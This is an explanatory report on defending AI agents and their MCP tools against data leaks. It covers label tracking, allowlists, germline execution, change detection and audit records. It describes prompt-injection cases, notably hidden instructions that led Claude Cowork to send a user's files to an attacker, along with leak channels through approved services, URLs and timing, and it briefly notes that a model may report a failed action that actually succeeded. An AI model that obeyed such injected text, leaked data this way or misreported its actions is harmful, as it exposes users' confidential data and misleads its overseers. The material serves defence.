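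SPA partly accounts for malicious tools. It can treat everything a tool returns as untrusted, and whoever sets it up can prohibit a tool from receiving secret data. It can also run a tool in a container without network access, but a repository tool would be useless there. SPA still relies on correct policies and on each tool name referring to the program the user intended.

Flowsh, the newest of these systems, follows labels through the programs themselves. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, presented it in November as a replacement for the shell in which agents run commands. A command can start any number of other programs, so nobody can reliably predict its effects from its text. Flowsh runs the command in a Bubblewrap sandbox and monitors what it reads:

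1. The command starts with the label of the agent's context.
2. An eBPF monitor records each file the command opens, and a proxy records what it receives from the network. Flowsh adds the labels of these inputs to the command's label.
3. Before the command sends anything to another machine, the proxy checks whether data with that label may go there. It holds back any request that fails, because nobody can undo a disclosure.
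4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies them if they all comply with the policy. If any of them doesn't, the user approves or rejects the command's changes together.
5. Flowsh stores the label with each changed file, so the restrictions still apply when another command reads the file in a later session.

AgentLoupe also labels files, but it uses the labels to trace an action afterwards, while Flowsh uses them to decide whether to allow the action. If a command reads a confidential design document, Flowsh treats everything the command sends or writes afterwards as confidential, so it doesn't need to understand or trust the command's code.

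The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals but completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded when Flowsh worked without human approval, even when the attacker fully controlled what the model wrote after the injection.

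These losses look much smaller than SPA's, but the two systems were tested on different tasks and Flowsh could request approval. Flowsh covers only commands that the agent runs through its shell, so a local MCP server that the host starts separately would need similar monitoring of its own.

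## What if a tool leaks data to a destination it is allowed to contact?

When a host starts a local MCP server outside a system such as Flowsh, an allowlist may be the only limit on where the server can send data. The allowlist doesn't limit which data the server can send to approved destinations.

Suppose a company's agent uses a tool for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text. The tool sends each page to an online OCR service, so the service has to be on the allowlist. The company is willing to send the service its invoices but not its payslips. A firewall that checks only the destination address will let the tool send either.

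### A leak through Anthropic's own service

The virtual machine in Anthropic's Claude Cowork can contact only approved addresses. These include the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork needs it to work. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) reported on 14 January that the security company Prompt Armor had found a way to get a user's files out through that address.

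Anthropic describes an attack that exfiltrated data even though the "sandbox worked perfectly." A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and sent other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its allowlist.

Anthropic, which had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. A service that answers questions may also store files for any customer, so anyone reviewing an allowlist needs to know what each listed service can do, as well as who runs it.

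To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes on only requests that carry the temporary token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use somebody else's account. Anthropic's servers could not make this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

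The fix depends on telling the right account from the wrong one, which is easier for Anthropic because it runs the service and issues the tokens. It wouldn't help the company with the OCR tool, because that tool uses the right account at the right service and only the choice of page is wrong.

### Mcpguard-dynamic and the limit of its allowlist

Meta released mcpguard-dynamic, an open-source sandbox for MCP tool calls, on 27 May 2026. A policy lists the files a tool may open, the programs it may start and the destinations it may contact. The sandbox enforces the policy in the kernel with eBPF programs and can reapply it on each call.

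Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested this kind of leak in November. They wrote narrow policies for a session of six tool calls, in which an agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to an OCR service and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog. They then swapped in altered tools that still did their advertised jobs. Each had a valid signature, which proves who published the code but not what it does.

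One altered tool tried to contact a machine that was not on the list of allowed destinations. The four configurations of mcpguard-dynamic that use its eBPF programs blocked this in every trial, and the three without them never did. Another altered tool disclosed personnel and board data to the OCR service, which the policy allowed it to contact, and succeeded in every trial under all seven configurations.

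The researchers also used a language model to generate 91 variants of a tool that reads notes. Every variant produced the same output as the original and leaked a canary when nothing restrained it. An allowlist of the type mcpguard-dynamic uses stopped all 71 variants that contacted an unlisted machine but none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

The allowlist's overall success rate of 78% means little because it depends on how many variants of each type the model happened to generate. If the two counts had been swapped, the rate would have been 22%. Aun and colleagues also note that their collection doesn't show how common such code is. The complete split between the two groups is more informative because it suggests that a destination check offers no incidental protection against leaks through approved services.

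They regard this result as a limit of the approach, not a fault in Meta's software. Mcpguard-dynamic is meant to control where a process may send data, not which data it sends, and it worked as intended. They therefore saw no need to notify Meta. This seems fair to Meta, but users may wrongly assume that each approved destination receives only suitable data.

That reading relies on an assumption that the researchers call invocation purity, which is that a tool call sends each destination only data that the destination may see. A tool can break it in two situations:

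- The tool's process usually runs for the whole session, so it may still hold data from earlier calls.
- A single call may involve several items that different recipients may see.

Reapplying the policy on each call doesn't help in the first situation, because the process keeps its memory between calls. Systems that label tool replies, such as CaMeL and FIDES, rely on a related assumption that a reply depends only on the current call.

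Kernel rules can depend on what a program has already done. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents BPFENCE, which has templates for such rules. One template prevents a program that has opened files of one kind from opening files of a competing kind. Another forbids certain operations, including sending data over the network, after a chosen event. BPFENCE covers 14 kinds of event, of which it can block 13 and only observe the other.

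A rule of this type could cut off the OCR tool's network access once the tool had opened a payslip. But the tool could not then process invoices until somebody restarted it. The rule would also miss a payslip that the agent passed to the tool inside a call, because the tool would never open the file itself.

### Labels and clearances

Aun and colleagues propose a different defence, called germline execution, which limits what the tool's code can read. It builds on secure multi-execution, a 2010 technique that runs a program once for each level of secrecy.

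Each item of data has a label, which is a set of tags, and each possible recipient has a clearance, which is also a set of tags. A recipient can be an outside service or the agent itself. If ℓ(x) is the label of item x and c(d) is the clearance of recipient d, the rule is:

x may go to d ⇔ ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

The recipient's clearance must include every tag on the item. In one of the researchers' workflows, a tool sends an invoice, tagged *finance*, to an OCR service and returns a payslip, tagged *hr*, only to the agent.

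| | OCR service, cleared for {finance} | Agent, cleared for {finance, hr} |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, labelled {finance} | May receive it | May receive it |
| Payslip, labelled {hr} | May not receive it | May receive it |

The organisation that deploys the tool sets the labels and clearances. The tool's author lists the destinations that each function may contact, but listing a destination doesn't clear it to receive any data.

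### One call, step by step

The germline is a process that contains the tool's code and never receives user data. Nothing that happens during a call passes back into it. The name comes from the biologist August Weismann's theory of heredity, in which changes to an animal's body don't pass into the cells that produce its offspring.

A trusted program called the broker creates temporary copies of the germline and handles all their communication. For the invoice and payslip, it works like this:

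1. At installation, the host checks the tool's signature and starts the germline. The tool loads its code and does its usual preparation, without a network connection and with read access only to approved files that hold no user data.
2. When the agent calls the tool, the broker compares the labels with the clearances, without reading the items. It finds two groups of recipients. The OCR service may see only the invoice, while the agent may see both items.
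3. Before making each copy, the broker checks that the germline has no open channel or shared memory through which data could travel between copies. If it does, the broker refuses to run the tool.
4. The first copy receives the invoice. It also receives the payslip's name, but with nothing inside.
5. This copy asks to send the invoice to the OCR service. The broker sends it and gives the reply to the copy. It then discards whatever the copy returns and kills the copy, along with any programs it started.
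6. The second copy receives both items. It also asks to contact the OCR service, but the broker doesn't send this request. If the request is identical to the first copy's, the broker supplies the reply it saved earlier. If not, it records the mismatch and returns a placeholder.
7. The second copy returns its result to the agent. The broker labels the result {finance, hr} and kills this copy too.

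Any hidden code in the tool runs in both copies. The first copy has no payslip to leak, and the second has the payslip but can't reach the OCR service. The service receives the invoice once, as it would have without the extra copy.

The broker makes a copy for every group of declared recipients, even if the tool doesn't end up contacting them all. It could make fewer copies by waiting until the tool tries to contact a destination, but then whether a request arrives could depend on secret data and so reveal one bit of it per call. In one test, the receiving service recovered all 64 bits of a secret when the broker waited, and none when the broker made copies for all declared recipients.

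Since the copies don't survive a call, a tool that needs to remember something must save it through the broker. The broker keeps separate storage for each level of clearance and labels what it saves. If one call saves personnel data and a later call retrieves it, the later result carries the *hr* label, so a host that checks labels can refuse to publish it. Developers would have to change any tool that relies on its own memory to keep data between calls.

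### What the noninterference proof establishes

Aun and colleagues prove that germline execution provides noninterference for each destination, provided that their assumptions hold. In simplified form, whatever reaches destination d is a function of five things:

requests to d = F(public details of the call, items d may see, saved data for d's clearance, clock and random seed, permitted replies)

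The exact function F depends on the tool's code, which may be malicious, but its inputs for the OCR service don't include the payslip's contents. If only the salary on the payslip changed, from 3,000 to 4,000, the service would receive exactly the same requests. This is true however the hidden code tries to disguise the figure, so the broker doesn't need to recognise a leak to prevent it.

Noninterference is stronger than the explicit secrecy that FIDES guarantees. Germline execution can offer noninterference because it covers only tools, not the model that calls them. If the model has read the payslip, the contents may still influence its next call. The broker sends the host a label with each result, and the host needs a system like FIDES to act on that label.

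### Results against the alternatives

The researchers built a small artificial home directory with documents, databases, code, email drafts and credentials, and planted fresh canaries in the protected items for each trial. They ran 51 attack cases three times each, or 153 runs per defence. A run counted as a leak if a canary reached a recipient without the necessary clearance.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, of 153 | Share |
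|---|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 | 74.5% |
| Signature check and labels on replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Germline execution | 0 | 0% |

Clearing a tool's memory between calls reduced leakage from 33.3% to 9.8%. But a new process for each call still leaks if one call mixes items with different labels, and so does using one copy that holds all the data. Only the full design, with separate copies for different recipients, had no detected leaks.

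The researchers wrote the altered tools by hand and built their own versions of the competing defences. The row with limits on files and destinations, for instance, represents the approach of AgentBound and mcpguard-dynamic, but the researchers didn't test either program. Their detector could decode several common encodings but might have missed others. The zero is therefore most convincing alongside the proof, which doesn't depend on how a tool encodes data.

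Germline execution also had no detected leaks in the 91 generated variants or in the six-call session used to test mcpguard-dynamic. All 99 steps of the harmless sessions were completed under every defence. In another test, a language model chose every call in seven document tasks. With germline execution, the model completed all seven, whether the tools were harmless or altered, and no canary leaked.

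### Speed and compatibility

With the prototype's own tools, a call that needed one copy took a median of 10 to 49 milliseconds, depending on the tool. Starting a new process for each call, the usual way to clear a tool's memory, took 2 to 28 times as long.

Copies run one after another, so their speed advantage over a new process shrinks when a call needs several. A task with three copies took 97.3 milliseconds, compared with 102.8 for a new process. In the researchers' harmless session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. A company whose tools regularly combine data for different recipients would need more copies.

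Aun and colleagues also made 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers, which tell the time, fetch web pages, query SQLite databases and read Git repositories. Every result matched the unprotected server's, except for the current time. Median response times ranged from 1.2 to 18.4 milliseconds without protection and from 39.0 to 110.3 milliseconds with it. Few users would notice the delay, because the model usually takes much longer to respond. In the test with a language model, the median task took 2.04 seconds with germline execution and between 1.81 and 1.97 seconds with the other defences.

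These servers are favourable test cases because none of the tested functions needs to keep much state between calls. A tool that keeps a browser window or a login open between calls could be much harder to run this way. The prototype also supports only Python servers on Linux, and each deployment serves one user.

### Evidence for an auditor

A mismatch between two copies can show that a tool tried to use data improperly. In the example, the second copy might send the OCR service a different request from the first. The payslip could have caused the difference, but so could saved data or the tool's use of random numbers.

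To find out whether the request depends on the payslip, the broker later reruns the tool under the first copy's conditions, once with the payslip and once without it. All the copies share an artificial clock and random seed, so a tool that doesn't leak the payslip should behave identically in both runs. If the request changes every time the payslip is present and never when it is absent, the request depends on data that the service isn't allowed to receive. Anyone with the same tool and data can repeat the check, which takes about a third of a second. The record needs protection because it may contain the confidential items.

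A harmless tool that read the time and chose a random number was falsely flagged in all 20 test runs without the shared clock and seed, and in none with them.

This evidence is often unavailable because most calls need only one copy, which leaves the broker with nothing to compare. In the 153 attack runs, the broker recorded 12 mismatches from four altered tools, and replay confirmed that three of those tools had used data improperly. Germline execution can therefore keep a company's payslips private for months without revealing that one of its tools is malicious.

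Other audits may also miss the leak. A static scanner flagged only one of the researchers' 52 altered releases after they disguised the code. A short test with decoy data, similar to a canary test, flagged 28.

### What the proof assumes and excludes

The proof assumes that the kernel, the broker and the signature check work correctly, and that each copy can communicate only through the broker. If a tool escaped through a flaw in the kernel, the guarantee would no longer apply. The broker's core and its related components have 999 lines of code, few enough to review carefully, but the Linux kernel is much larger.

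The labels must also be right. If somebody labels a payslip *finance* by mistake, the OCR service may receive it. Aun and colleagues identify writing labels and clearances for every document as the main burden on users. They supplied the labels themselves in their tests, so the results don't show how accurately a company would label its own files.

The proof treats the function's name, its arguments and the item names as public. Every copy receives them, so a tool could send the OCR service a file name such as `dismissal-letter-Omar.pdf` even though the file arrives empty. More seriously, many tools take ordinary text as an argument. In the running example, the model could put the leaked API token in a web address and ask the web-fetch tool to retrieve that page. Germline execution alone would not stop this leak, because it treats the address as public. The host would have to track that the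 token was secret and refuse the call.

The proof also does not cover timing. A program can reveal data through when it acts, even if its messages are harmless. In tests, a hidden channel between copies running at the same time carried 38 to 48 bits per second. Running the copies one after another cut this to at most 0.61 bits per second. At those rates, a 128-bit key would leak in about three seconds when the copies run together and about three and a half minutes when they run in turn. The proof also excludes leaks through the physical behaviour of the processor.

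Remote tools receive weaker protection because the broker can't copy a program that runs on somebody else's machine. The broker treats a reply from a remote tool as if it may contain anything the tool has ever been cleared to receive. In one test, this prevented a leak of two canaries that ordinary labels had allowed. But it also blocked all three of a harmless tool's attempts to post publicly, while ordinary labels blocked one.

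Finally, the proof covers only data disclosure. A request to delete a project contains nothing secret, so the broker would deliver it to any permitted code-hosting service. Preventing the deletion requires a separate control over actions, such as the grants in Liu's HCP. Aun and colleagues suggest that each copy could also run under mcpguard-dynamic's policy, but they have not measured the combination. That policy would limit which files and programs the copy could use, but it wouldn't stop the deletion either if it allowed the tool to contact the service.

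## Does an audit still hold after the tool or its settings change?

An audit covers one version of a tool, under one configuration, with one set of calls. Suppose SandScope makes 40 calls to version 1.4 of the repository tool and finds no canary in the responses. The developer then installs version 1.5 and gives the tool access to a second folder. The result no longer covers the tool in use, because the new version may contain a leak and the new folder holds data the test didn't include.

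The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, needs a way to notice when a tool or its settings change, and has to confirm that the restrictions on the tool still work.

### What can change

The code a tool runs can change even when the tool's version number doesn't. Most tools use libraries by other authors, and many accept any recent version of each library. Two people who install the same release a month apart may therefore run different code.

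A tool's description can change without any installation, because the server sends it whenever the client asks for the list of tools. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration replaced its harmless description this way. Agents can also call new tools at runtime, which the NSA lists among MCP's risks, so an agent may use a tool that nobody has tested.

The owner of a remote server can replace its code at any time, and the auditor can't inspect either version. The security company Wiz points out in its *Research Briefing* that remote servers may also store login details, internal documents or customer data. An auditor can send fake data and compare the replies from month to month, but can't tell from them what the server keeps.

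Even a program on the user's own machine can behave differently after a change elsewhere. Roy and Narang describe such a case in *AI Agent Governance* (Docker, November 2026). A researcher called Cereblab intercepted traffic from the coding agent Grok Build and found that it was uploading the user's project in the background. About 5.1 GiB from a 12 GB project had left the machine before the recording stopped, and the traffic included fake secrets that Cereblab had planted. On 13 July, a server-side change turned off whole-project uploads, and they were still off when Cereblab retested later that month. Tests before and after that date would have given opposite results, even if the user had installed nothing in between.

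### What pinning, hashes and signatures prove

Version pinning means telling the installer to use one exact release instead of the newest. Developers can pin libraries too, usually with a lock file that lists the version of each one. Pinning prevents surprise updates but delays security fixes until somebody tests and approves the new release.

A version number is only a label. To check that the files themselves are the same, an operator can compare cryptographic hashes. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value, and even a one-character change to the data gives a different value. The rule for running a file is simple:

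run the file ⇔ H(current file) = H(audited file)

An operator can also hash the tool definitions, meaning the names, descriptions and argument schemas. If the description of `get_issue` changes from "Returns an issue" to "Returns an issue and its comments", the hash changes. The hash doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so a person still has to read it. If the developer rewrites the code behind `get_issue` without changing the definition, the hash stays the same.

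Code signing adds information about who released the code. The publisher computes a signature for the files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these files, but it doesn't show how the code behaves. The altered tools in Aun and colleagues' experiments all had valid signatures.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
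|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The installer requested the same release | Whether the libraries and files are the same |
| Hash of the package and its libraries | The files match the ones the auditor tested | Settings, input data and anything the program downloads later |
| Hash of the tool definitions | The model reads the same names, descriptions and schemas | The code behind them |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed these files | Whether the code is safe |

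These checks cover only the tool definitions on a remote server, not the rest of its code. Remote attestation, which Haven's design requires, could prove which program the server runs, but an auditor would still need to examine that program.

Operators can also weaken a check by identifying a tool too loosely. According to VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, a company can approve MCP servers by web address, exact start command or name. Whoever writes the configuration chooses the name, so a name rule doesn't verify which program starts, what address it connects to or who published it. An exact command is safer, but if it doesn't specify a version, it may still fetch new code.

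### Approval on first use

The security company Trail of Bits released a beta version of mcp-context-protector in July 2025. It is a wrapper that sits between the host and an MCP server and checks whether the server's description of itself has changed. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) explains how it works:

1. The user sets up the host to connect to the server through the wrapper.
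2. At first, the wrapper blocks everything. The host can't call the server's tools or even receive their descriptions.
3. The user reads the tool descriptions, the parameter descriptions and the server's general instructions to the model.
4. If the user approves them, the wrapper saves a copy and lets the host use the server.
5. If a tool later appears or changes, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

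The wrapper withholds descriptions as well as calls because a hostile description can influence the model as soon as it enters the context, even if the model never uses the tool. The review screen also makes visible the terminal control codes that attackers can use to hide text from a person reading a description.

This method is called trust on first use because it compares later copies with the first one the user approved. It gives no protection if the description was already hostile when the user approved it.

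The wrapper also can't detect new code behind an unchanged description. If the repository tool's author adds a line that sends the API token to an outside machine, the wrapper will keep allowing calls. It can optionally pass tool results to a separate program that looks for prompt injection, and hold back suspicious ones until the user releases them. That wouldn't catch this leak, because the token would never appear in a result.

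Trail of Bits compares the wrapper with two alternatives. A scanner that inspects a server at installation may find a hostile description, but it won't find one that arrives in a later update. The Extended Tool Definition Interface, a proposed revision of MCP, would use signatures to verify a server's configuration. Developers of hosts and servers would have to change their software and manage keys, whereas the wrapper works with existing programs.

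The main practical problem is that people have to read the changes. The provider of a large online service may update its MCP server every time the service changes. Trail of Bits expects users to tire of the alerts and miss signs of an attack. It recommends that security engineers review frequent updates centrally. The low refusal rate among Claude Code's testers supports this concern. The announcement reports no tests of how well people review changed descriptions.

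### Where existing defences apply

In a rug pull, a tool behaves well until people trust it, then turns malicious. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) use this attack in their April analysis, *MCP-DPT*, to show why one checkpoint isn't enough. A registry, the catalogue from which people install servers, can examine only what the developer submits. The harmful behaviour may appear months later, when only the host can notice it.

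They sort 49 attacks by the part of the system that could stop each one earliest: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection or the registry. They also name a fallback for each attack and judge which attacks each of 13 existing defences could plausibly detect, block or limit.

Eleven of the 13 defences address tool poisoning, but only one addresses an attacker who intercepts messages between client and server. Four of the defences work only before a tool runs, so they can't detect a tool that changes its behaviour during use.

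These are judgements about design, not measurements of how many attacks a defence stops. The percentages in the paper are also inconsistent. According to the text, only one defence covers any attacks on the network connection, but the summary table lists two others at 25% each. ToolHive, a program for deploying servers, covers every registry attack in that table but none in the attack-by-attack table. The general pattern is more believable than any single figure. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, not where the defences would have the most control.

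### Checking that a sandbox policy is in force

An unchanged tool can become more dangerous if its sandbox stops enforcing the rules. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the policy files that companies use to control its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub did so because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced," as quoted in *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the consultancy Convective. A misplaced comma could therefore remove a restriction without anyone noticing.

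Some products are designed to fail safely. Snowflake's *Managed settings* describes a desktop application that switches to a restricted mode that denies actions by default if it can't read its policy file. In September, GitHub (2026) added a sandbox to the Copilot app. The sandbox reports an error and refuses to run commands if the operating system can't enforce the policy. It is off by default, but GitHub (2026) announced in October that companies can now require it.

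When a company distributes its policy as a file, even a valid file may not reach every machine, and GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that machines that don't receive it remain unrestricted. Policies from GitHub's servers take up to about an hour to update on a running client. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code session left open for weeks can lag behind a policy change.

The policy may also reach a program that can't apply it. VS Code can run Anthropic's Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex alongside Copilot, but neither enforces Copilot's managed sandbox and permission rules, so VS Code disables both by default when such rules exist. An administrator can allow the agents again, but they then run without those protections.

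The most direct check is to try something that the policy forbids. VS Code advises administrators to test both an approved task and a harmless action that the policy should block. For the PDF converter from the earlier examples, the test might look like this:

| Action | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Convert a PDF in the approved folder | Works |
| Open a dummy file in a forbidden folder | Blocked |
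| Contact an approved address | Works |
| Contact a test address that isn't on the allowlist | Blocked |

The approved actions matter because a broken network connection would also make the last action fail. For the same reason, the tester should confirm that the dummy file exists and that the test address responds from outside the sandbox.

VS Code's guidance also tells administrators to check what happened rather than rely on the agent's reply. A model may refuse a forbidden request itself, which leaves the sandbox untested. It may also report that an action failed when it succeeded. Running the forbidden command directly inside the sandbox avoids both problems.

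Convective recommends keeping these tests in a script and repeating them after every change, since an update can disable a rule that worked at first. It also recommends listing every place where an agent can run, because Copilot's local sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines.

Docker's November article applies the same idea to Docker Sandboxes. Roy and Narang refer to an earlier trial that started with all outbound connections blocked. The user then allowed the addresses the task needed and inspected requests to other destinations, including usage reporting. Roy and Narang found it most useful to watch a real request fail at the sandbox's boundary.

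The November article covers controls on network access, file access, credentials and MCP servers. Its demonstration, a simple bank administration program, tests the first two. Docker sells the product tested, so the article is more useful as a model for an operator's own tests than as independent evidence that the product is secure. According to the article, a network rule can restrict where data goes but can't prove what the recipient does with it.

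### Records that somebody else can check

A customer or regulator may want to verify an audit without simply trusting the auditor. They need to know exactly what the auditor tested. For the repository tool, the summary of a record might contain:

```
tool:         repository server 1.4.2, package hash 9f3c...
libraries:    lock file hash 20de...
definitions:  six tools, hash 71ab...
host:         example-host 3.1, example-model
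policy:       project folder read-only, code-hosting service only
canaries:     token variable, two files, all arguments
calls:        40, with arguments, results and times
```

The policy line should describe the rules in force during the test, which may differ from those in the policy file. VS Code also recommends recording the user account and machine used for each test, since both can affect which rules apply.

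The record also needs links between events, such as AgentLoupe's labels, because the order of events doesn't show which one caused another.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes what influenced an action from what evidence supported it. The stranger's issue influenced the agent's request for the settings but gave the agent no good reason to make it. A record that links events only by cause can't show whether an action was justified.

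Nobody should be able to alter the record later without detection. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is event number i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing event 12 changes its hash and every later one, but someone who controls the whole record could recompute all the hashes. To guard against this, the auditor can give the latest hash to an outside party, who can later check that it still matches. This protects events already in the record, but it can't show whether the monitor missed an event or recorded it wrongly.

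A third party should be able to repeat the test. The record should therefore contain the exact tool calls, because the model may make different calls if it is given the same user request again. It should also contain the random seed and clock setting, as in germline execution. If the tool relies on an online service, the auditor can save the service's replies, but a rerun with them tests only the tool, not the service as it is now.

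Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing agents, including research systems, benchmarks and standards. Few of the systems both kept detailed records and supported several uses of them, such as checking safety, finding the cause of a failure and recovering from it. None of the benchmarks tested the whole chain from the original evidence to the final action. The works also rarely reported records that reveal tampering or prove which software produced them.

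The survey may have missed such systems, because the researchers found works by starting from 15 well-known ones and following citations. They also classified the works without an independent second reviewer. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints that had not been peer reviewed, and most of them were about monitoring and restricting agents at runtime, where the survey found the largest gaps. Still, an operator who needs a record that will stand up to outside scrutiny should check whether a monitor protects its logs, and may have to add that protection separately.
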